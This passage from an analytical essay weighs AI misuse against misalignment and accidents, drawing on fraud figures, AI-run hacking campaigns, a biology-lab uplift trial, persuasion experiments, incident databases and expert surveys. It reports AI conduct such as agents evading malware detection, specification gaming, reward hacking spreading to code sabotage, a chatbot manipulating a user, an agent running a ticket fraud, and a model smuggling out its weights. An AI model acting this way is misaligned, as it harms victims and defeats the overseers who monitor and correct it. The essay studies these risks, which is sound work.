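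AI probably adds more to some frauds than to others. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists fake social media profiles, cloned voices and forged identity documents among the things scammers make with AI. Scammers could always write fake profiles, although AI lets them write many more. Voice cloning probably adds more, because few scammers could otherwise imitate a woman's grandson on the phone.

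Fake intimate images are a stronger case. Making a convincing nude picture of a classmate used to take patience and skill at editing photographs, and an image generator removes the need for both. Most of the people who now make such images probably could not have made them before, so nearly all of the harm they do is uplift. This argument is based on how people make the images. No trial supports it, and the lack of systematic evidence that Bengio and colleagues noted for misuse in general applies here too. The ten types of crime with the largest losses in the FBI's figures do not include such images, and dollar losses would not measure most of the injury.

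### Espionage and hacking

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company first noticed in mid-September of that year and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to get into about 30 organisations around the world, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently.

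That percentage is the best-known figure in the debate about misuse, but it measures Claude's share of the work, not uplift. If it refers to labour, and people would otherwise have done all the work, a team that did only the remaining 10 to 20 per cent could run five to ten times as many operations. This is an upper limit, because the team would also need more targets worth attacking and more people to read what it stole. Like other state groups, GTG-1002 probably gained more in scale than in ability.

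Anthropic's 2026 report describes larger thefts, though Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they are not typical. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and rebuilt the malware when it was detectable. Defenders used to slow such groups by learning to recognise their tools, but Anthropic argues that a capable attacker can now, at least in theory, replace the tools faster than defenders can learn to recognise them.

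ShinyHunters is a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of working with the group took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records. They also got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. One of them broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, so some of these victims would probably have lost their data even without AI.

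AI's contribution is easier to see when the criminal is unskilled. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described someone with only basic coding skills who was selling ransomware written by AI. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for misuse in hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the dangerous users now differed from the rest in how well they directed AI agents, rather than in technical skill. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 per cent of these users had AI write malware or other attack tools. The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught, and Anthropic could see what they asked for but not what they would have done without Claude.

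Google's evidence depends less on one company's chatbot records, because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins at other organisations. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described gains in attackers' productivity. But in May, Google reported the first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit (a way of using a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about) that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented that by finding it first.

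In September, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes the nearest case, in which a criminal used a coding chatbot and a set of instructions to steal thousands of login details in under six hours. By November, Google had found a fully autonomous system. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* reports that the system could find a weakness, write the attack and carry it out without a person directing each step. It apparently targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. Google also described an August campaign against hundreds of organisations that used the same Australian print management software. The attackers had used language models to compile lists of targets.

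Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly exploit known flaws that victims have not fixed, but much faster and on a larger scale. Google sells AI for defence, so it has a reason to stress the threat, but its figures are broadly consistent with his account. According to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, the number of exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-day exploits rose only from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, before jumping to 22 in August. But the number of published flaws also nearly doubled, so exploits may have increased partly because attackers had more flaws to choose from. Defenders using AI to search their own software presumably found some of those flaws.

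AI has therefore very probably made hackers faster and allowed each of them to attack more victims. Criminals evidently think so, since they steal access to AI models. Mandiant has seen thieves run up more than $100,000 in charges on a victim's account in a day. There is less evidence that AI makes attacks more sophisticated. IT-Administrator reports that the automated tools have so far been fast but poor at concealing their activity, and a computer scientist quoted by Information Age thinks well-resourced states still have an edge in long, targeted operations. For most of the period, it was unproven that AI helped attackers find previously unknown flaws, and one month's jump is not enough to settle the question.

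### Weapons and laboratory work

A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test seems to have failed, because within hours the group was asking Claude why. The group already had the hardware and some expertise. Claude saved it labour, but Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever put a working weapon into use.

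Biology matters more to the argument about catastrophe, and there is a randomized trial of how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

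Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the difference means very little, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it. AI may have helped with growing cells, one of the easier tasks, in which 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. The AI group also got further through most tasks, even when they did not finish them.

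Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 per cent of novices would succeed with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that 28 per cent would succeed with AI, with a range from 15 to 52 per cent. The trial is therefore compatible with AI slightly hindering novices, having no effect or helping them considerably, although the estimated probability that it helps is about 85 per cent.

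The benefit was smaller than experts had predicted. Specialists and skilled forecasters expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the group without AI to complete the central tasks. The models often got the genetic sequences wrong, which novices would have found hard to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

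The model's estimate for the three central tasks together was 1.3. Of the 1,000 people imagined earlier who would release a deadly pathogen if they could, one had the skill, and multiplying that number by 1.3 adds less than one person. The trial also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, since Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials.

The trial doesn't rule out uplift. Because so few people succeeded, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. One of the two funders, the Frontier Model Forum, was set up by AI companies and advised on the design but had no authority over it. The best estimate is that the models of mid-2025 gave novices in biology a modest uplift, and a large one is unproven.

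Trained scientists may gain more, because they can tell when a model is wrong. Anthropic's 2026 report describes five cases of biological research that worried the company. Everyone involved was a working scientist, and Anthropic does not accuse any of them of intending harm. One spent weeks using Claude to plan and analyse research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters had limited this scientist to its weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed this because the project aimed to weaken the virus. The draft might otherwise have taken several weeks, but writing the application is a small part of the research.

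### Persuasion

The evidence from trials is much stronger for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

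| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Further coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, raised their score to 9.7 but did not close the gap. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as a human. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down.

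In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These causes are lawful, but some of the findings also apply to dishonest ones. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. Someone using an AI system to lie would therefore be at little disadvantage, and could hold far more conversations at once than a room full of human scammers.

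The effects faded, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading matters less for fraud, where the victim has to believe the lie only until the money is sent, than for attempts to change a country's politics.

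Persuading a paid volunteer to give up 21 pence of a bonus is also very different from persuading a pensioner to give up her savings. The participants had agreed to a conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes in the first experiment, whereas most people ignore messages from strangers. The trials show that AI can out-argue skilled people in writing, but not how much this adds to real scams or propaganda, where reaching people and holding their attention may be harder than persuading them.

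### What developers say about their newest models

In their safety policies, AI companies promise stronger precautions for models that reach certain levels of ability. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it described GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the next level, "Critical". Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get access to Astra's full hacking abilities.

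In June, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which sets out its tests of the two models, that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping people create novel chemical or biological weapons. Help for well-resourced groups is a different worry from the one Hong and colleagues tested. These groups already have laboratories and trained staff, so a model could help them a good deal while doing little for a novice.

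Both judgments rest largely on the companies' own tests. A company may gain from making its model sound formidable or from setting a threshold that its model has not quite reached, so it is hard to tell the direction of any bias. The tests measure what a model can do, but uplift also depends on what its users could already do. Astra's hacking skills would help a teenager more than they would help a state agency full of experts. Hong and colleagues found that models that did well on written biology tests were much less useful to novices in a laboratory.

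Recorded misuse can't yet show how much stronger models help malicious people, because almost all of it involves weaker ones. The cases Anthropic reported include only one misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, in which someone tried to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic credits those models' stronger safeguards for the lack of hacking cases, which is plausible, but it can report only the misuse it detects.

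## What incident counts and expert forecasts can show

The FBI's fraud figures and Anthropic's reports on banned accounts cover only deliberate harm. Databases of AI incidents also cover accidents, so they seem to allow a direct comparison of accidents and deliberate harm.

### Six ways for AI to do harm

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traced how the use of AI systems led to harm in more than 200 incidents and found six recurring mechanisms. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's collection of cases drawn mostly from press reports.

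| Mechanism | Intended? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes | Apps that turn an ordinary photo of a woman into a fake nude |
| Misuse | Yes | Users of the forum 4chan made a voice-cloning tool imitate celebrities saying hateful things |
| Attack on an AI system | Yes | Users tricked ChatGPT into ignoring its rules and explaining how to commit crimes |
| AI failure | No | Faulty software in Arkansas miscalculated how much home care disabled people should get |
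| Failure of human oversight | No | Britain cancelled visas after reviewers trusted software that had flagged 97 per cent of English tests as suspicious |
| Integration harm | No | Starbucks' scheduling software gave staff constantly changing shifts, often at short notice |

Those incidents were not a random selection, so Hoffmann also sorted a random sample of 200. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, far more than any other mechanism. Another 48 were either misuse or harm by design, but Hoffmann could not tell which, because outsiders rarely know whether someone abused an existing model or built one to cause harm. Several mechanisms can contribute to one incident, so the counts don't add up to 200. Most of the incidents were unintentional.

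Accidents therefore seem to outnumber deliberate harm in this record, but that is weak evidence for the danger of specification gaming. Hoffmann concludes from the 89 failures that people keep using AI for jobs it can't do reliably, which is a problem of incompetence. The Starbucks software is closer to gaming because it prioritized cost savings without accounting for the staff's need for predictable hours and incomes, much as the insurance agent failed to account for fairness. Many of Hoffmann's examples also involve systems built for a single purpose, so the sample is a poor guide to what general-purpose agents will do.

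### Intentional on whose part?

The AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1,618 by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that the number of reported incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024.

Researchers at MIT use a language model to classify these incidents by cause and type of harm. They report that about half were intentional and that malicious use is the largest of their seven categories. The AI Incident Database displays MIT's labels for 988 incidents, of which 560 (57 per cent) are unintentional, 416 (42 per cent) are intentional and 12 are neither. The two results may differ because they cover different periods, since MIT finds that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

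Hoffmann and MIT also mean different things by "intentional". MIT uses the word for harm that was an expected result of pursuing a goal. Hoffmann looks for an intention to do harm and, in borderline cases, assumes there was none. If a company expected its scheduling software to disrupt its employees' lives but used it anyway to save money, the harm might be intentional under MIT's definition but not under Hoffmann's.

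The intention can be the AI's own. MIT also keeps the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks that other researchers have described, and gives each risk the same kind of label. PromptRiskDB, a website about threats to AI systems, has a copy of the entry on specification gaming. If the copy is accurate, MIT's researchers list the AI as the cause and its behaviour as intentional. This fits their definition, because an agent that steals an answer key expects to score well as a result. But no human wanted it to steal the key, so anyone who treats the intentional share as the misuse share would wrongly count specification gaming as misuse.

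Of the 988 incidents, 416 are labelled intentional but only 281 have a human as the main cause, so in at least 135 of the intentional incidents the main cause is an AI system or is unclear. At most eight of the 988 incidents, less than 1 per cent, can be gaming as MIT defines it. MIT puts reward hacking under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", one of five headings in its category for safety problems and failures, and 253 of the 261 incidents in that category are under a different heading, for unreliable systems. Some gaming may be elsewhere in the data. For example, a recommendation system that spreads false stories because people click on them would probably count as misinformation.

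MIT's definition doesn't separate misuse from everything else, and this seems to be a bigger problem than careless labelling. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two human reviewers agreed on the right labels for ten incidents, and researchers compared the labels that eight language models gave. Cause, which includes intent, was the easiest for the models to classify. Ten incidents is a very small test, but it suggests that models can apply the definition fairly consistently.

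### Which incidents get recorded

Journalists have to notice an incident before it can reach most of these databases. A fake video of a prime minister promoting an investment scheme is easy to recognise and makes a good story. According to an earlier roundup from the AI Incident Database (2026), deepfake scams are prominent in the database because they are prominent in the news. Hoffmann similarly thinks human misuse may be overrepresented compared with less spectacular harms such as bad shift schedules.

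The counts also depend on the editors' interests. Between May and July 2026 they added 148 incidents, including 27 scams and 25 attempts to influence politics or public opinion. Fourteen of those 25 were about Kosovo, because Atherton had become interested in fake videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local news. This produced a useful record of cases that the international press had mostly missed, but he warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. If he had spent the same time looking for errors in hospital software, the share of unintentional incidents would probably have been higher.

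Counting every incident equally also gives minor incidents as much weight as serious ones. Atherton's list has one entry for scammers who used AI images of a missing dog called Hazel to ask her owners for a fake vet payment, and another for the same scam with a dog called Archer. It has only one entry for Google's earthquake alert system, which reportedly underestimated a 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people.

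Laboratory incidents usually become public only if a company or its victim discloses them. Only 2 per cent of the incidents in MIT's tracker happened before the AI system was released. Yet the companies and security researchers investigating agent incidents in September 2026 had tens of thousands to look through. Even if nine in ten were trivial, the rest could outnumber all the entries in the AI Incident Database. Misuse also goes unrecorded, and the Cambodian scam network that dealt with hundreds of people would count as a single entry. Nobody knows which kind of harm the databases undercount more.

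Hoffmann points out that some harms never happen as separate incidents. Students who rely on AI may learn less, and people who spend their evenings with AI companions may lose touch with their friends, but neither harm produces a single event that a reporter could cover.

A larger database does not solve these problems. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 entries. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so the total includes a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI might cause asset prices to collapse, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. One entry for actual harm combines real attacks on Canadian government networks with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. Language models select the entries from news reports and label them, and the OECD's *Overview and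 methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says the entries probably cover only some of the world's incidents. Because the labels don't record intent, the monitor can't show whether misuse or accidents are more common.

### Frequency and severity

Even a perfect count would not show which danger is worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people misuse AI 1,000 times a year and each case costs 1 unit, for a total of 1,000 units. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that would cost 1,000,000 units. The expected cost of the accident is

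1/100 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units a year,

which is ten times the cost of the misuse. In 99 years out of 100, however, a database would show 1,000 cases of misuse and no accident.

This does not mean that accidents matter more. If the rare event were an engineered pandemic and the 1,000 small cases were software errors, the same calculation would put misuse first. The answer also depends heavily on the probability of the disaster. At 1 in 1,000, its expected harm would equal that of the small cases, and at 1 in 10,000, it would be a tenth as large. An incident database can't supply this probability for a disaster that has never happened.

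Severity is hard to judge even for events that have happened. In MIT's test, the two reviewers rated ten incidents for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement scored 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Weighting incidents by severity therefore depends partly on the reviewer's judgment.

### What experts expect

Surveys can cover events that have not happened, but most cover AI as a whole. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. An answer of 5 per cent could have come from someone who feared only terrorists using AI or from someone who feared only AI escaping human control. Results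 also depend on who answers. The audience at a Harvard event, who had chosen to attend, gave a mean of about 50 per cent on a similar question beforehand.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts that covered misuse and misalignment separately. The survey ran in three rounds in late 2025, and after each round the experts could read one another's anonymous reasons and change their answers. The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, first if companies and governments carried on as they were, and then if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. The table gives the average answers, in per cent, for four of the risks.

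| Risk | Existing practices | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5 | 12 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 | 12 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0 | 11 |
| Misalignment | About 17 | 9 |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" means people using AI to attack others, so on these figures experts think catastrophic misuse is somewhat more likely than catastrophic misalignment. The gap is small, though, and the 95 per cent interval for weapons and cyberattacks under existing practices (15.1 to 27.5 per cent) includes the estimate for misalignment. The top row doesn't help compare the two risks, because it covers harm from dangerous abilities whether the cause is a malicious user, a misaligned system or an accident.

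The experts estimated probabilities only for risks in their own field, so the people who judged misalignment were partly different from those who judged weapons. If specialists tend to take their own subject seriously, this could raise every estimate. All the experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8 per cent. Political disinformation, which is also mostly misuse, came third with 22.1 per cent, and misalignment was not in the top five. The survey took place before the agent incidents of 2026, which might have changed some of these answers.

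It is also unclear what kind of catastrophe the experts had in mind. An event qualified if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in financial losses or did comparable damage to, for example, democracy. A cyberattack could plausibly cost $100 billion without killing anyone. Forecasters in tournaments with a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, put the probability by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent.

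Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under existing practices. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be at least 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against adding up the risks like this, because the same event could count under several headings or one catastrophe could make another more likely. Such a high figure still suggests that some of the individual estimates are too high, or that many experts were thinking of the same few events.

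### Whether the numbers mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor object that such probabilities lack a sound basis. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and astronomers could calculate asteroid YR4's chance of hitting the Earth from its orbit. There are no past AI catastrophes to count and no tested theory of how one would happen, so an expert's estimate is largely a personal impression. Writing it as 21.0 per cent makes it look like a measurement. Saeri and colleagues partly accept this, and describe their figures as summaries of expert beliefs, not "calibrated real-world frequencies".

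The usual reply is that people have to set priorities anyway. Saeri and colleagues cite risk management guidance that organisations have limited resources and must deal with some risks before others. If a government spends heavily on fighting fraud and almost nothing on containing AI agents, it is acting as if it had judged the second risk to be small. An explicit estimate at least lets other people see and dispute that judgment.

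This is a good reason to make estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate. Where they are poor, it can be more useful to work out how likely a disaster would have to be to change a decision. In the invented example, the disaster deserves more attention than the everyday misuse if its yearly chance is above 0.1 per cent. Someone who is sure that the chance is far above or below that threshold doesn't need a precise figure, but the published forecasts fall on both sides. The highest tournament estimate, 0.35 per cent by 2030, comes to 0.07 per cent a year even if spread over only five years. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a disaster from misalignment at 9 per cent over five years even with precautions, or nearly 2 per cent a year. The tournaments asked about much larger disasters, though, which would deserve attention at a lower probability.

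## Whether the two kinds of harm can be separated

Experts can give misalignment and AI-assisted attacks separate probabilities only if they can tell the two apart. The usual reason for separating them is practical. Shah and colleagues group risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because stopping a hostile person takes different measures from stopping a hostile system. They don't treat these groups as strictly separate. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, and they would combine the measures against both kinds of risk to stop it.

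Critics think the division is misleading even as a rough guide. Some say it hides carelessness or leaves out the harm that competition does. Others say a real disaster would need both a person and a machine to go wrong, so there would be no point in asking which was responsible.

### What the word "accident" leaves out

Many authors use "accident" for any harm from AI that nobody intended. In a forum post about risks to humanity's survival, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that contrasting accident with misuse is harmful. He expects companies to release dangerous systems recklessly, ignoring the harm to everyone else, unless regulation stops them. In his view, calling a resulting disaster an accident makes it sound unforeseeable, while calling it misuse makes it sound like a supervillain's plan, even though almost nobody wants to destroy the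 world. He thinks most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everybody in return for a large personal gain.

Several readers replied that calling something an accident doesn't excuse anyone. Rohin Shah, first author of DeepMind's safety plan, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Another reader noted that the American commission on the Three Mile Island accident, a partial meltdown at a nuclear power station, assigned plenty of blame. But one reader said that road safety specialists are abandoning the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody was at fault.

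This disagreement is partly about wording. One reader proposed the plainer test of whether the people who switched the system on wanted the outcome. Krueger's complaint doesn't undermine that distinction, which is useful because if nobody wanted the outcome, looking for someone with bad intentions won't prevent the next one. But the test leaves out what people knew. A company that could not have foreseen a failure gets the same label as one that had several warnings, as OpenAI did before its agents attacked Hugging Face. A regulator would want to treat the two companies very differently.

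The contrast can also skew which problems people discuss. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, argues that debate about releasing models focuses too much on malicious builders and users. It attributes many of today's most pressing risks to casual abuse, unsuitable uses and the actions of well-intentioned developers.

### Harm that comes from competition

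Krueger also believes that most of the existential risk from AI is "structural", like climate change, though he gives no figures to support this. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) set out the idea in more detail in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, where they argue that people who sort harms into misuse and accidents look only at the last step in a chain of causes.

Their best example is the self-driving Uber car that killed someone in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that system off. They feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

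Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the risk would have stayed about the same if one person had behaved differently. If so, it is more useful to ask what made the harm likely than what triggered it. The answer for the Uber case is mixed. Leaving the brake on would have prevented that death, so the decision to turn it off mattered. But a more cautious engineer would have had the same boss and the same competitors, and might have been overruled.

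A technology can sometimes contribute to harm without malfunctioning or being misused. Some historians think Europe's railways helped to cause the First World War, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry that AI could similarly undermine nuclear deterrence. If AI became good enough at tracking missiles and submarines, a government might fear losing its nuclear weapons to a first strike and escalate early in a crisis, even if AI systems did none of the fighting. They say it remains to be seen how plausible this is.

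Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, extends the argument to groups of AI agents. He says that alignment does not "compose", meaning that well-behaved systems can form a badly behaved group. In one study he cites, teams of agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics, although their models had all been trained on the same written principles. He concedes that none of the studies he cites showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so they are weak evidence for his claim.

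His examples of feedback are more convincing. If software sends more police to an area, they will record more crime there, and the software may then send still more police, even if the records from each place are accurate. AI also makes it easy to submit hundreds of comments or applications to a public office that had relied on the effort required to limit their number, though each submission might be proper.

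The obvious fix is to add a third category. Shah and colleagues have one for harm that nobody could have prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls, but they set it aside because such problems usually need new rules or institutions that a developer can't supply. In his reply to Krueger, Shah also raised the concern that the label "structural" can suggest that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. At Uber, however, particular people chose to switch off the brake. Großmann wants whoever deploys an agent, or gives it resources, to remain identifiable and accountable for what it does.

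### Whose values a bad outcome serves

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines a businessman, Bob, who is considering an AI system that plans company strategy and will determine whether his business thrives or struggles. Bob suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as companies buy petrol vehicles even when their owners expect climate change to be catastrophic. The systems slowly gather wealth and influence, and eventually devote all the resources in the universe to keeping many 21st-century businesses nominally successful.

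The outcome looks like misalignment because the strange goal belongs to the machines. It also looks like misuse, because Bob knew what he was choosing and preferred it. For the legislators who left the decision to people like Bob, it may have been an accident. Grace concludes that an outcome can't always be traced to one party's values, because Bob and the machines each got something they wanted at everyone else's expense.

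She is right that no single label fits the story, but changing some of the causes would help more than changing others. If Bob alone refused, his competitors would buy the systems and the ending would be the same. If the systems' goals did not lead them to accumulate control, Bob's business could thrive without costing everyone else their future. A law that applied to all the Bobs might work too. The story also depends on the machines gathering power for centuries without anyone taking it back, which is as conjectural here as in the older arguments about power-seeking.

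### After the first instruction

In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) suggested dropping the distinction. Someone who misuses an agent tells it to pursue a harmful aim on its own. From then on, the agent may behave much like one that adopted the aim without being told.

Ngo argues that preventing the two kinds of harm takes much the same technical work. A company needs many of the same tools to monitor its AI agents as to monitor its customers. A model that behaves well until it "changes its mind" is hard to detect for the same reason as one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted to change its behaviour. Secret messages that lead one AI system to corrupt another resemble jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get round a model's safety training.

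He would replace both categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems trying to grab power illegitimately. Defenders would often not need to know whether the humans or the AI systems were in charge, and in his view the size of the group matters more. Wide access to AI is the main worry if the danger comes from small groups, and concentrated control is the main worry if it comes from large ones.

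This works well for defences that protect the target of an attack, such as the email filters and access controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But several useful defences act on the first step. A company can refuse a request, close a fraudster's account or report him to the police. None of these would have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because no malicious customer had asked for it. The term "misaligned coalition" also leaves out a lot of ordinary harm, such as the chatbot's flattery of its users and the Cambodian scams, neither of which involved an attempt to seize power.

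The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt keeps the two categories but argues that each danger makes the other worse. He starts with unwanted drives, persistent patterns of behaviour that push towards an outcome the developers did not build in. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot showed something closer to a drive than a simple error when it insisted on the wrong year and tried to manipulate a user into agreeing. Drives can come from reward hacking, or from a useful skill that carries over to the wrong situation, as when a well-fed cat keeps hunting birds.

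Steinhardt expects training to restrain most drives, since a system that did only one thing would score badly on everything else. Misuse could remove that restraint. If attackers used AI for something like the 2014 Sony hack, which he attributes to North Korea, the system might acquire a general drive to copy itself and infect new targets, and then spread well beyond Sony. People who misuse AI are also likely to take fewer precautions. Steinhardt expects some of the largest risks to come from misuse combined with unintended drives. His evidence is mostly analogy, but MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that a model trained on tasks it could cheat on also began to sabotage code, which makes it more plausible that one kind of bad behavior leads to others.

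### Three cases in the middle

Suppose a man gives an agent $5,000, tells it to double the money in a month and adds that he doesn't want to know how. The agent sells tickets to concerts that don't exist. He never asked for fraud, so this is not misuse in the strict sense. Whether it is misalignment depends on what he would have said if the agent had asked him. If he wouldn't have minded, the agent did what he wanted and went against only its developer's intentions.

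Experiments suggest that some people give vague orders for this reason. In *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an early version of a study by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), people instructed machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. They asked for more cheating when they didn't have to tell the machine exactly what to do, for example when they could set it a high-level goal. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that machines were often more willing than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

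The division correctly separates this man from one who orders a fraud, and it shows that the developer needs to fix the agent, which should have refused to sell fake tickets. But it misses his decision not to know. Großmann warns that people can describe almost any harmful result as "unintended" if nobody specified the intention beforehand. He would follow negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time. That standard counts against the man, because he had removed the obvious safeguard himself. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that even a shopping agent may exceed its implied authority, which covers what its user can reasonably be assumed to have allowed. An agent that may not ask questions has no good way to find out the limits of that authority.

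Harm from an AI system can shift from accident towards misuse without any change to the software. Suppose a video app ranks clips by how long people watch, and after a year the company's own researchers find that this keeps teenagers awake at night. At launch, the harm came from a bad proxy. If the managers read the study and keep the measure because it is profitable, they knowingly accept the harm. A participant in the discussion of Krueger's post wrote that "a known side-effect is not an accident". The harm is not strictly misuse either, because it is not the managers' aim.

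People who call the app misaligned also have to say with whom. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society, depending on the context. The app does what the company wants, but not what the teenagers' parents want. Separating the two kinds of harm helps to identify the mechanism, which determines what measure would stop the harm. Better methods for specifying goals won't help if the company doesn't want a better goal. As with Uber's brake, regulation or liability has to change what the company gains or loses by its choice.

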